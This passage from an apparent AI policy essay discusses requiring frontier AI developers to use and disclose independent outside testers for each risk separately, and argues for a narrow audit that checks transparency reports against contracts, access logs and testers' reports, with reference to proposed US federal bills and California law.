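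The duty would have to apply to each risk separately. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 would have satisfied a general duty to use some outside tester, even though Anthropic reportedly left out UK AISI. A separate duty for cyberattacks would have required Anthropic to name another tester or explain why it had none.

Companies could respond to a disclosure rule with standard excuses about security or time. Requiring them to list the organisations they approached and say who refused whom would make this harder, because a rejected tester could publicly dispute the account. But the developer would still choose the tester, and nobody would routinely check whether its report was accurate.

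### An audit of the transparency report

That last problem requires an auditor, though perhaps only one with a narrow role. According to the Cato Institute, the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan, would have required transparency reports and had independent third parties validate them. It would also have funded government experts to evaluate the audit results. Obernolte's later FRONTIER Act would instead have auditors check compliance with the framework and, at the biggest developers, have licensed assessors judge whether the safeguards are adequate. It does not expressly require the auditors or the assessors to check the transparency report.

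An auditor of the transparency report would compare each statement about outside testing with the contract, the access logs and the tester's own report, and would check that the list of tests was complete. This answers the objection that the state can't detect a false report. It also largely resolves concerns about scarce auditors and missing standards, since the work is close to what accounting firms already do and might take a small team a few weeks. Such an audit is also less likely to give false comfort, because the auditor would vouch only for the report's accuracy.

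The audit would not show whether the company had kept the other promises in its framework or whether its safeguards were effective. The audit's value would also depend on what the law required the report to contain. Under the current wording of California's law, an auditor might be able to do little more than confirm that an outside firm had taken part. If the report also had to describe the firm's access, its findings and the limits on its work, the auditor could tell readers whether the company had described them truthfully.
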